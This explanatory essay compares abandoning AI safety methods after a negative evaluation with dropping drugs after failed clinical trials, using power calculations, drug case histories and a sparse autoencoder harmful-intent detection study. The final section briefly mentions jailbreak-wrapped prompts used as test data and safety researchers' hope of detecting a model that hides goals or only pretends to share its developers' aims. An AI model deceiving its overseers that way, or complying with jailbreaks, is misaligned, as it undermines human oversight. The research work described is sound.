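# Why a failed evaluation of an AI safety method is different grounds for abandonment from a failed clinical trial

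## What can one negative result show?

A safety method is a technique meant to make AI systems safer, or easier for people to understand or supervise. Examples include interpretability tools, which help people see what happens inside a model, and ways of training a model to give honest answers. Researchers test whether a safety method works by running an experiment called a method evaluation. Sometimes the method does no better than a simpler existing one, and the researchers must decide whether to keep working on it. Drug developers have faced the same decision for decades, and medicine has lost some effective treatments because a developer gave up after a failed trial. Whether AI safety could lose useful methods in the same way depends partly on how much a single failed test can show.

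### How researchers test a safety method, and how they test a drug

Evaluating a method requires a baseline to compare it with, a model to try both on, a task and an outcome measure. Suppose a team wants to detect when a chatbot states something false that it has the information to get right. The method might be a new interpretability tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features people can name. The baseline might be a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activity to detect one chosen concept. The team picks a model, collects a few thousand true and false statements from it, and counts how many of the false ones each detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the new tool catches no more than the probe, or so few more that the difference could be luck, the result is negative. This shows that the tool did not beat the probe on the chosen measure in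 this setup, but the team chose the setup, and a different model or task might have produced a different result.

Drug testing follows a more settled order. *Step 3*, an overview of clinical research by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, describes three phases before approval. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates. The developer then decides whether there is a dose worth trying on patients, and about 70% of drugs move to phase 2. This phase takes up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts from several months to two years. It is too small to establish whether the drug helps, so the developer has to judge whether the early data on efficacy and side effects justify paying for a much larger trial. About a third of phase 2 drugs move to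 phase 3, which enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to test whether the drug benefits them. The developer then applies for permission to sell the drug, runs another trial, or stops.

AI safety methods have no testing process as orderly as that of clinical trials. An evaluation might be a quick pilot or the tenth test of a mature technique, and the team that ran it can decide for itself what to do next.

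### Three readings of the same failure

A negative result may mean that the method does not work, but a method that works can also produce one. The team may have tested too few examples (or the trial too few patients), so that chance variation hid the benefit. Or the test may have been unable to detect success at any sample size. If the baseline already catches 99% of the false statements, a better detector can improve on that rate by at most one percentage point, and collecting ten times as many statements of the same kind will not raise that limit. In either case, a negative result for a method that works is a false negative.

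Tests of AI models for dangerous or useful abilities are ambiguous in much the same way. *5.9 Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, points out that when a model fails to show a capability, it may lack it, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. GPT-4 looked incapable of playing Minecraft until researchers gave it suitable supporting software. The textbook also notes that changes as trivial as numbering the answer options instead of lettering them can shift a model's accuracy by around five percentage points. This evidence comes from testing models rather than safety methods, but if a safety method trails its baseline by three points on a similar task, an equally trivial detail of the test could explain the whole gap.

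A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A trial that is very likely to detect a large benefit can still be likely to miss a modest one, so calling a study "well powered" means little without stating the effect size it was designed to detect.

### Assay sensitivity, and a trial in which the known drug failed too

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline developed with European and Japanese regulators, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The same idea applies to evaluations of AI safety methods. A trial demonstrates its assay sensitivity when the drug beats placebo, but generally not when it finds no difference. FDA therefore allows that when a drug fails to beat placebo, either the drug was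 ineffective or the study, as designed and conducted, could not have distinguished an effective drug from placebo.

A trial can fail to detect the effect of a working drug for many reasons. Patients may skip their pills or take other medicines. Clinics may enrol people who do not have the disease or who would have recovered anyway. The FDA lists depression among the conditions in which drugs known to work don't reliably beat placebo, even in well-controlled trials, because patients on placebo improve considerably and the drugs' effects are small or variable.

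As a check, the FDA suggests a three-arm trial that includes the new drug, a placebo, and a drug that earlier trials have shown to work. If the established drug beats placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect an effective drug, and the new one probably failed because it doesn't work. If neither beats placebo, the new drug's failure is much harder to interpret.

*Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports an awkward result, in which even a standard antidepressant did not beat placebo on either primary outcome. The trial randomly assigned 340 outpatients with major depression, at 12 US clinics, to eight weeks of St John's wort (a herbal extract), placebo, or the antidepressant sertraline. One primary outcome was the fall in each patient's score on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's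 rating of severity. Scores fell by 9.20 points on placebo, 8.68 on St John's wort and 10.53 on sertraline, and neither treatment differed significantly from placebo. The other primary outcome, full response, was most common on placebo, at 31.9% of patients, compared with 23.9% on St John's wort and 24.8% on sertraline. Sertraline did beat placebo on a secondary measure, the clinicians' overall rating of improvement.

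The Study Group explained what each control arm contributed. Without the placebo arm, St John's wort could easily have seemed as effective as sertraline. The sertraline arm raised the question of whether the trial could have detected any antidepressant's effect, and without it readers would have taken the result as evidence that St John's wort does not work. The group noted that established antidepressants fail to beat placebo in up to 35% of trials. Duke University coordinated the study, but Duke Health titled its press release *St. John's Wort Ineffective for Depression*, which did not reflect this doubt about the trial.

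Sertraline failed in a trial that was too small to reliably detect a benefit as small as the one it showed. The investigators had planned for 85% power to detect a full response in 55% of patients on St John's wort against 35% on placebo, for which 112 patients per group were enough. With that many patients, the trial could reliably detect an effect size (the gap between the groups divided by the spread of patients' scores) of 0.40 or more. Sertraline's effect size was 0.24 on the Hamilton scale, which the investigators considered normal for an antidepressant. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found the same figure in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* when they pooled the FDA's trial data on four newer antidepressants that the agency had approved.

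With an effect size of 0.24, the standard formula for comparing two groups of 112 patients gives a power of about 43% instead of 85%, before allowing for the 28% of patients who left the trial early. A typical approved antidepressant would therefore have been more likely to fail this trial than to pass it. Reaching 80% power would have required roughly 270 patients in each group.

Failures of this kind are routine in the field. Turner and colleagues found in the FDA's reviews of 30 trials of those four drugs that the agency had judged only 15 positive. The clearest example is levomilnacipran, which succeeded in four trials but failed in one phase 3 trial, *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled study of flexible doses of levomilnacipran ER*, where patients improved more on the drug than on placebo but not significantly more. That failure was very likely a false negative. Vilazodone's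 record is harder to interpret. It has two positive trials and five negative ones, and most of the negative trials used doses other than the 40 mg that succeeded both times. A developer that had treated any one of those five as final would have dropped a drug that the FDA went on to approve.

For some drugs, an effect small enough for half the trials to miss may hardly be worth finding. That depends on how large a benefit has to be before a treatment counts as working. A team testing a safety method needs to decide this before it picks a sample size, not after the method has failed.

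### How much belief should survive

Power also determines how far a failure ought to lower one's confidence in a method. Write p for the chance, before the test, that the method works, and α for the false-positive rate, the chance that a useless method passes. A working method fails with probability 1 − power and a useless one with probability 1 − α. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a method works after a negative result:

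p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − α)]

If 250 of 1,000 methods work (p = 25%) and α is 5%, then at 80% power an average of 50 working methods and 712.5 of the 750 useless ones will fail the test. The 50 working methods are mistakes, and they make up about 6.6% of the 762.5 failures. At 50% power, 125 working methods fail, and the share of failures that are mistakes rises to about 14.9%.

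| Chance that the method works, before the test | After a failure at 80% power | After a failure at 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 6.6% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 34.5% |

The starting estimate matters about as much as the quality of the test. Someone who gave the method a 50% chance of working and then saw it fail a good test should still give it a slightly higher chance (17.4%) than someone who started at 25% and saw it fail a poor one (14.9%). But the starting estimate, p, is also the least certain number in the formula. A drug developer can look up how many drugs get through each phase, while a team with a new interpretability tool has little to go on beyond its own judgement and a few loosely similar cases. The false-positive rate hardly matters, since halving α to 2.5% only lowers the 6.6% to 6.4%.

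At the extreme, if a working method passes the test only as often as a useless one, failing is not evidence either way, and the 25% stays at 25%.

The formula also counts only whether a trial failed, ignoring the size and direction of the difference it measured. Levomilnacipran missed significance although the results favored it, while patients on St John's wort improved slightly less than patients on placebo. If St John's wort starts with a 25% chance of working, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and the trial had 43% power, the formula leaves about 17%. The trial's published statistics allow a closer estimate, because they imply a standard error of about 0.95 points on the gap between St John's wort and placebo. Given that error, a result 0.52 points worse than placebo is nearly six times as likely if the extract does nothing as it is if the extract helps as much as sertraline seemed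 to (1.33 points more than placebo). By Bayes' rule, that ratio lowers the 25% to between 5% and 6%.

So the Study Group was right to say both that the trial may have had low assay sensitivity and that the complete absence of any trend in favour of St John's wort was still noteworthy. These remarks are compatible because a weak test can produce fairly strong evidence if the treatment does badly enough in it. This also applies to evaluations of safety methods, and is a good reason to publish the size and direction of the gap along with the verdict.

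### Stopping, or moving people elsewhere

A team with a 6.6% chance of being wrong has more than two options. Abandonment means stopping work on a method or treatment with no plan to return to it, while deprioritisation means moving people and money away but leaving a return open. A laboratory that reassigns most of an interpretability team, but keeps the code and writes down which result would change its mind, has deprioritised the method. If the code stops working and the last person who understood it leaves, the laboratory has abandoned the method, whether or not anyone decided to.

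Failed trials can lead companies to abandon more than the treatment that failed. According to *Placebo for depression*, the growing number of failed trials contributed to several drug companies' decisions to stop all research on medicines for brain disorders. *Why we need more research into the placebo response in psychiatry* lists late-stage failures among the main reasons for this withdrawal, and adds that strong placebo responses have made the trials less sensitive. If so, companies gave up a whole field partly on evidence from trials that were poor at detecting a working drug.

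Bayes' rule cannot say whether the remaining chance justifies stopping. That depends on what another test costs and what the method would be worth if it worked. As a rough guide, a second test is worth running when

(remaining chance that the method works) × (power of the new test) × (value of a working method) > (cost of the new test)

After a failure at 80% power, the chance that the method works is 6.6%, and a second test with 80% power is justified only if a working method would be worth at least about 19 times the cost of the test. After a failure at 50% power, the remaining chance is 14.9%, and about 8 times the cost of the same second test is enough. These figures leave out the harm done if a useless method passes the second test by luck and people come to rely on it, which could be considerable for a safety method. For a drug, the second test may be another phase 3 trial, with up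 to 3,000 patients and as much as four years of work. Many method evaluations cost far less to repeat, so a remaining chance that would rightly end a drug programme may be ample reason to test a safety method again.

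## How has medicine lost treatments that worked?

Nobody knows how many working drugs developers have dropped after a failed trial. If a useless drug passes an early trial by luck, it goes on to a larger one, which will probably expose the mistake. But a working drug that fails usually isn't tested again, so the mistake stays hidden. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers therefore know more about false positives than about false negatives. Most studies of drugs that fail in late development are also never published in medical journals, according to *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*.

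A simulation gives a rough idea of how large the loss could be, and a few drugs that failed and later returned show how it happens. Those drugs returned because somebody kept working on them, so they may not be typical of the drugs that never did.

### A simulated pipeline

Burt and colleagues imagined 100 treatments entering phase 2, of which 25 work. In their version of current practice, phase 2 trials have a 5% false-positive rate and 50% power. A treatment that passes must then succeed in two phase 3 trials with 90% power each. On average, 12.5 of the 25 working treatments fail at phase 2. Another 2.4 fail at phase 3, because a working treatment has only an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of passing both trials. That leaves 10.1 of the 25 working treatments, or 40.4%.

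| Phase 2 design | Working treatments lost at phase 2 | Working treatments lost at phase 3 | Working treatments that survive | Useless treatments that enter phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5%, power 50% | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 (40.4%) | 3.8 |
| α = 5%, power 80% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 (64.8%) | 3.8 |
| α = 1%, power 50% | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 (40.4%) | 0.8 |
| α = 20%, power 95% | 1.3 | 4.5 | 19.2 (76.8%) | 15.0 |

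Raising phase 2 power to 80% takes about twice as many patients and saves 64.8% of the working treatments. Making the threshold stricter costs more, saves no working treatments, and removes three useless ones that would almost certainly have failed at phase 3 anyway.

The best design combines a lenient threshold (α = 20%) with 95% power, and saves 76.8%. By the standard formula it needs about 2.2 times as many patients as the 50% design, only slightly more than the 80% design, because a working drug passes a lenient threshold more easily. But it lets 15 useless treatments into phase 3 instead of about four. Burt and colleagues assumed that a phase 2 study costs $40 million, a phase 3 study costs $163 million, and each successful drug returns $2.5 billion. On those figures, profit rises by about half in the 80% design and by about three quarters in the lenient one, even after the extra spending.

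These figures come from a model, not from counts of real drugs. If only 10% of the treatments entering phase 2 work, raising power to 80% is worth the money only where the cost per patient is fairly low. The paper cites a review of neuroscience research for its assumption of 50% power, and that research may be a poor guide to drug trials in general. The model also assumes that every negative trial ends a treatment's development, though Burt and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes continue based on weak evidence or a promising subgroup.

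There is some reason to think that developers often let near misses through to phase 3. In the model of current practice, 16% of treatments go on to phase 3, but the FDA's overview of clinical research puts the real share at about a third, which is closer to the 39% in the lenient design. If developers already let near misses through, they probably lose fewer than half of their working treatments at phase 2.

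Even under the gloomier assumptions, most drugs that fail at phase 2 don't work. Only 14.9% of the 83.8 failures are treatments that work, as in the earlier table. At phase 3, the model puts that share at about 39% (2.4 out of 6.1), even though the trials are much better. Treatments that reach phase 3 have already passed one test and have a 77% chance of working, so even a good trial's negative result leaves considerable doubt. The phase 3 figure depends on phase 2 successes being as trustworthy as the model assumes, and many real ones are not.

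### Was it the drug or the trial?

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the P Value*, offer a procedure for working out why a late-stage cancer trial failed. They start by sorting results into five classes:

- **True negative:** a sound, adequately powered trial finds no benefit.
- **False negative:** an effective therapy misses statistical significance because of flaws in the trial's design, execution or analysis.
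- **Inconclusive:** the results lean towards a benefit but do not establish one, often because the data are immature.
- **Positive but irrelevant:** the result is significant, but patients gain little.
- **Nonsuperior but clinically valuable:** the treatment is about as effective as the existing one and has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects.

They then look for a cause, such as too few patients, unsuitable patients, a bad dose or combination, departures from the protocol, or a statistical problem. Depending on what they find, they recommend running a redesigned trial, doing further validation, narrowing the group of patients, or accepting that the treatment does not work.

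Some of these causes, such as patients switching or refusing treatments, have little to do with sample size. In a trial of the kidney cancer drug pazopanib, 51% of the placebo patients switched to the drug once their disease progressed. The hazard ratio for death (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was 0.91, which was not significant. After statisticians adjusted for the switching, the ratio fell to 0.50. In a lung cancer trial of radiotherapy after surgery, 23.9% of patients refused the radiotherapy, and the benefit appeared only among patients who had followed the protocol. Neither reanalysis is as trustworthy as the original randomised comparison, since patients who switch or refuse may differ from the rest.

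Classifying a failed trial as a true or false negative requires a judgement about whether the treatment works, which is the question in dispute. Li and colleagues call the liver cancer trial LEAP-002 a false negative because its hazard ratio for death was 0.84, with a P value of 0.023 against a required 0.019. They call the lung cancer trial PACIFIC-2 a true negative, although its hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.85. The two cases do differ, since the evidence for an effect was weaker in PACIFIC-2 (P = 0.247) and the trial found no benefit on death alone. But that P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.12, which is compatible with either a substantial delay in progression or none. LEAP-002 would be better described as a "probable false negative" and PACIFIC-2 as showing "no clear benefit".

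I would not expect any classification to avoid this problem.

 Its practical value lies in the list of causes to check before anyone drops a treatment.

Searching a failed trial for a subgroup that benefited is also risky. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. Li and colleagues advise extreme caution with evidence from a subgroup alone.

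### The wrong dose

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin is an antibody that carries a cell poison to leukaemia cells. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2000 for older patients with relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia, at 9 mg per square metre of body surface on days 1 and 15. According to the review *Acute myeloid leukemia*, the approval was based on three phase 2 studies with 142 patients and required later randomised trials to show a benefit.

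The main US trial, *A phase 3 study of gemtuzumab ozogamicin during induction and postconsolidation therapy* (2013), added a single 6 mg dose of gemtuzumab to the first round of chemotherapy. The drug did not improve remission or survival, and 5% of the patients who received it died during that round, compared with 1% of the others. Pfizer withdrew it from the US market in 2010. But patients on gemtuzumab received 45 mg a day of the standard drug daunorubicin, while the control group received 60 mg, so gemtuzumab had to make up for the lower dose before it could show any advantage.

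Another phase 3 trial, ALFA-0701, gave 271 patients aged 50 to 70 the same chemotherapy with or without three 3 mg doses of gemtuzumab, on days 1, 4 and 7. The total dose was higher than in the US trial (9 mg instead of 6), but each dose was smaller. Patients on gemtuzumab went a median of 17.3 months before treatment failure, relapse or death, compared with 9.5 months on chemotherapy alone, according to the FDA (2017). Lambert, Pautas and Terré reported no difference in early deaths in *Gemtuzumab ozogamicin for de novo acute myeloid leukemia*. Overall survival was better with the drug, but the difference was not statistically significant.

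The two trials differed in too many ways to prove that the dose was responsible. Better evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 788 patients to a single dose of either 3 mg or 6 mg. *Gemtuzumab ozogamicin and novel antibody-drug conjugates in clinical trials* reports that 3% of patients on the lower dose died within 30 days, compared with 7% on the higher dose. A dangerous blockage of the liver's veins affected 0.5% of patients on the lower dose and 5.6% on the higher dose. The lower dose produced at least as many remissions.

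*The Addition of Gemtuzumab Ozogamicin to Induction Chemotherapy in Acute Myeloid Leukaemia* (Hills, Castaigne and colleagues, 2014) pooled individual patient data from randomised trials with conflicting results and found a survival benefit in patients without high-risk chromosome changes. The FDA approved gemtuzumab ozogamicin again on 1 September 2017, seven years after its withdrawal, at a lower dose and on a different schedule. Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre, said in a press release quoted by PharmTech that the drug's history showed why developers should examine other doses and schedules.

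### The wrong patients

Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some lung cancers. The FDA approved it in May 2003 based on phase 2 trials. The phase 3 trial ISEL then compared it with placebo in 1,692 patients whose cancer had persisted after earlier treatment. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports a median survival of 5.6 months on gefitinib and 5.1 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.89, P = 0.087). In June 2005 the FDA restricted the drug to trial participants and to patients it was already helping.

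By then researchers had discovered why only some patients responded. Two papers in 2004 linked strong responses to mutations in the EGFR gene. *Translatability scoring in drug development* puts the response rate at 71% in patients with such a mutation and 1% in those without, and estimates that 10 to 15% of patients in Western countries carry one. *EGFR-mutated lung cancer* reports that the rates in ISEL were 37.5% with a mutation and 2.6% without.

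A benefit confined to a small group of patients is very hard to detect in a trial that enrolls everyone. If one patient in eight can benefit, the average effect across the trial is one eighth of the effect in that group. The number of patients a trial needs rises with the inverse square of the effect, so this trial would need about 64 times as many patients as one that enrolled only those who can benefit to have the same power. Even a trial of 1,692 people can be a weak test of such a drug.

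The mix of patients cannot be the whole explanation, though. Erlotinib, a similar drug, lengthened median survival from 4.7 to 6.7 months in a trial of 731 patients not selected for the mutation. ISEL's patients had already been heavily treated, and gefitinib's dose may have been too low. Still, the mutation helped researchers decide which patients to study next. The IPASS trial enrolled 1,217 patients from groups more likely to carry it, mostly people who had never smoked, and found a clear benefit in those who had the mutation. European regulators approved gefitinib in 2009, and the FDA approved it for patients with the mutation in 2015, ten years after restricting it.

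### The wrong animal

Compactin was the first statin, the class of drugs that now lowers cholesterol in millions of people. Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, isolated it from a mould in the early 1970s. It blocked an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol, but when his team fed it to rats in 1974, the rats' cholesterol did not fall. Rats respond to the drug by producing much more of the enzyme, which cancels most of its effect, so testing more rats would not have shown what compactin does in people.

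Sankyo's compactin project survived because a colleague had laying hens to test the drug on. Laying hens have a lot of cholesterol because they put so much of it into their eggs, and compactin cut the level in their blood by as much as half. It later lowered cholesterol in dogs and in patients with very high inherited cholesterol. But Sankyo abandoned it in 1980, after pathologists suspected tumours in dogs on very high doses.

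Merck was developing a closely related drug, lovastatin, and suspended its own trials when it heard of the suspected tumours. It then ran further animal safety studies, resumed testing in patients and won FDA approval in 1987. Sankyo had good reason to take possible tumours seriously, but Merck paused instead of abandoning its drug, which gave it time to check whether the danger was real.

### Stopping a trial too early

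Futility stopping means ending a trial early because the interim data make success unlikely. *Assessment of futility in clinical trials* (2006) gives the usual economic reason for it, that the savings can go to more promising research. Statisticians often base the decision on conditional power, which is the chance of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the data still to come:

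conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)]

Here z is the test statistic at the interim look, and t is the fraction of the data already collected. The parameter θ is the average value z would reach in a complete trial if the assumed effect were true, and the choice of θ can decide whether a trial continues. A final z of 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability.

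One example is aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid protein from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, started two nearly identical phase 3 trials in 2015, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients between them. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes the plan for stopping them early. A trial could stop at the halfway point if its conditional power, the chance of a statistically significant final result given the data so far, was below 20%. To calculate that chance, the plan assumed that the treatment effect in the rest of the trial would equal the average effect across both trials.

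At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose were doing 18% better than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% worse in ENGAGE. Conditional power, the estimated chance that a trial would succeed if it continued, was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019. The FDA later asked for a recalculation using each trial's own effect, which gave 59% for EMERGE and still 0% for ENGAGE.

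The gap comes from the drug effect assumed for the rest of the trial. If exactly half of EMERGE's data were in, the formula gives a conditional power of 59% when the interim z is about 1.5. With the same z, conditional power is only 10% if the drug is assumed to have no effect from then on. Averaging an 18% gain with a 15% loss is close to making that assumption.

The averaging was defensible because pooling two trials makes the estimate more precise when they share the same effect. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a trial of a drug that works as well as hoped would wrongly cross the 20% line. This would happen 9.2% of the time using the trial's own data alone, and 4.6% of the time if the data were pooled with those of a twin trial in which the drug worked equally well. If the drug had no effect in the twin trial, the figure would rise to 17%. The interim results had already given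 reason to doubt that the two trials shared an effect. Changes to the protocol had also allowed more patients to reach the high dose, particularly in EMERGE, so the early data might not predict the later data well.

Data that arrived before the shutdown raised EMERGE's advantage to 22% and cut ENGAGE's disadvantage to 2%. The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, amid strong objections that the evidence did not show a benefit, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Whether the drug helps patients is still disputed, so it can't be counted as a working treatment nearly lost to a futility rule. But stopping early left researchers without two complete trials, which might have settled the question.

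### A drug dropped for business reasons

Developers can also drop a treatment that has not failed any trial. GLP-1 is a gut hormone that prompts the body to release insulin, and drugs that imitate it are now among the most widely used treatments for diabetes and obesity. In the late 1980s Pfizer funded early work on GLP-1 as a diabetes treatment at a small Californian company, but Pfizer ended the project around 1990. Jeffrey Flier, a physician who helped start the work, has recalled that Pfizer saw no market for an injected diabetes drug other than insulin.

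The first GLP-1 drug reached US patients in 2005. Pfizer's decision to abandon its project does not explain the whole 15-year wait, because natural GLP-1 breaks down in the blood within minutes and chemists still had to find versions that last. But a reader of Pfizer's portfolio in 1991 could not have told the discontinued diabetes project from one that had failed scientifically.

### Promising drugs that did not work

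The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) gives reason not to conclude from these cases that developers give up too soon. It covers drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising in phase 2 but disappointed in phase 3. Fourteen proved ineffective, one proved unsafe, and seven were both.

Continuing with some failed drugs would have harmed people, and torcetrapib is the starkest example. Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on it, and in phase 2 it raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol, as intended. A phase 3 trial then followed more than 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. Those on torcetrapib were 25% more likely than those on placebo to suffer a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. Semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, is another example. It reduced amyloid in the blood in phase 2, but in a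 phase 3 trial with over 1,500 patients, it worsened patients' thinking and daily functioning.

Several of the 22 had improved only a surrogate endpoint in phase 2, a laboratory measure that stands in for patients' health. But bitopertin had reduced symptoms of schizophrenia by 25% more than placebo in a phase 2 trial of over 320 patients, and two larger trials still found no significant benefit. Cases like these are a reason to doubt the simulation's assumption that a drug that succeeds in phase 2 has a 77% chance of working. If the real chance is lower, fewer of the drugs that fail in phase 3 are drugs that work.

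The collection cannot show how often abandonment is right. FDA staff chose the cases from a larger pool to illustrate the value of phase 3 trials, and did not try to establish why each product failed or why its developer stopped. Some cases are also ambiguous. A capsaicin skin patch for nerve pain in people with HIV succeeded in one phase 3 trial and failed in a similar one, and many antidepressants that work have similarly mixed results. Torcetrapib and semagacestat are easier to judge because patients did significantly worse on them, and a weak trial, though it can miss a benefit, seldom produces clear evidence of harm.

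### What trial specialists recommend

The most direct remedy is to give trials enough statistical power, particularly the early ones that determine whether a treatment is tested again. Burt and colleagues recommend larger samples, but also cheaper steps, such as taking repeated measurements from each patient, training staff to keep placebo responses down, and enrolling people who are more likely to respond. However, results from such carefully chosen patients may not hold for everyone else.

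Before concluding that a treatment does not work, its developer should check that the trial used a suitable dose, suitable patients and a suitable endpoint. An endpoint measured too early can mislead. In a trial of the immunotherapy nivolumab before lung cancer surgery, the first survival analysis missed its strict threshold, but in the final analysis 65.4% of patients on nivolumab were alive after five years, compared with 55% of the others. If a check finds a likely cause, Li and colleagues advise designing a new trial around it instead of repeating the old design in unselected patients. IPASS did this for gefitinib, where a reanalysis of ISEL alone would have left the question open.

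Stopping criteria should be set before the data arrive, and they should be cautious. Gallo and Roychoudhury illustrate the need for caution with a trial designed to have 90% power to detect a benefit of 10 points. If it shows a benefit of 5 points halfway through, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, so the drug may have no benefit or the full 10 points. They recommend treating a crossed threshold as a warning to examine all the data more closely, with the option of continuing to a second interim analysis. They also reject the view that aducanumab discredits futility stopping in general. If the data make clear that a drug is not viable, keeping patients on it exposes them to risk for no benefit.

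A developer should also record why it stopped developing a drug. Burt and colleagues complain that the information behind such decisions is often confidential, which makes it hard for others to learn from them. A useful record would separate evidence that the drug did not work from worries about safety, lack of money and doubts about the market, because some of these reasons stop applying sooner than others. A forecast of demand for injections can be out of date within a few years, but clear evidence of extra deaths remains a reason not to try the same drug again.

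If the first test of a treatment was weak and the potential benefit is large, the treatment deserves a second test before its developer abandons the whole line of work. In the simulated pipeline, repeating phase 2 at 80% power for all 83.8 failures would recover 10 of the 12.5 working treatments among them, using about eight trials for each one recovered. This works in the simulation because working treatments fail only by chance. But running the gemtuzumab trial again at the same dose, or feeding compactin to more rats, would probably have produced the same negative result with greater confidence.

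## What happened after sparse autoencoders failed a practical test?

In March 2025, a research team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it had spent much of the previous year improving, had performed worse than a far simpler method. An SAE rewrites a language model's internal activity in terms that people can try to interpret. The team then turned to other research. Its decision differed from a drug company's decision to drop a compound after one failed trial, because the team had more than one result to go on and kept using SAEs.

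### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of its network, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers want to use this list to identify which concepts the model is using, but the individual numbers are little help because each one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

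An SAE is a separate network that turns each activation into a list of features, usually much longer than the activation itself, and then rebuilds the activation from those features. Training forces nearly all the features to be zero for any given token. A large body of text may involve a huge number of concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few, so the few active features should correspond to the concepts in that sentence. With x for the activation, z for the features and x̂ for the rebuilt activation, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, as

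L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the features multiplied by λ, a weight the researchers choose.

Suppose an SAE could represent an activation either with many features, giving an error of 0.10 and a feature total of 12, or with a few, giving an error of 0.30 and a total of 3. At λ = 0.05 the losses are 0.70 and 0.45, so training favours the sparser version despite its larger error. At λ = 0.01 they are 0.22 and 0.33, so it favours the more accurate one. Sparse features are easier to read, but they lose some of the information in the activation. DeepMind's SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total size, which creates the same trade-off.

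Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, so to find out what a feature means, they collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask another language model what those texts have in common. Early SAEs had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

A linear probe starts from the other end. The researcher chooses a concept and labels examples in which it is present or absent. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activation, and the probe adds up the weighted numbers to get a score:

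score = w · x + b

A high score means the concept is probably present. A probe takes very little compute to train and run, but it can detect only the concept the researcher thought to label.

### What safety researchers hoped for

The boldest hope was that an SAE would list nearly all the concepts inside a model, so that people could search the list for signs of deception or hidden goals. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, connected this hope with a plan called "enumerative safety". Others, including Marks, wanted a rougher tool that would still help people debug strange behaviour or notice when a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

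Neither group had a good way to measure progress, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with. Researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, SAEs should already do something that simpler tools could not easily do. They would have counted it as a success even if SAEs only came close to a good baseline, provided they worked in a different way.

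### The harmful-intent experiment

The team tried to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. It used Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model whose weights anyone can download. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

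For training, the team combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. It wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It made others harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request. This gave 4,046 training examples. The 3,850 test examples came from different datasets, with two jailbreaks and two harmless transformations that were not used in training.

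The team scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new distribution. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With around 20 features, the SAE detectors were close to perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

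Before accepting this result, the team checked whether its SAEs were at fault. It had originally trained them on ordinary text, not chatbot conversations, so it trained them a little further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did no better.

The team also trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new distribution, or 0.039 lower with a finetuned SAE. The SAE was apparently losing information that mattered much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

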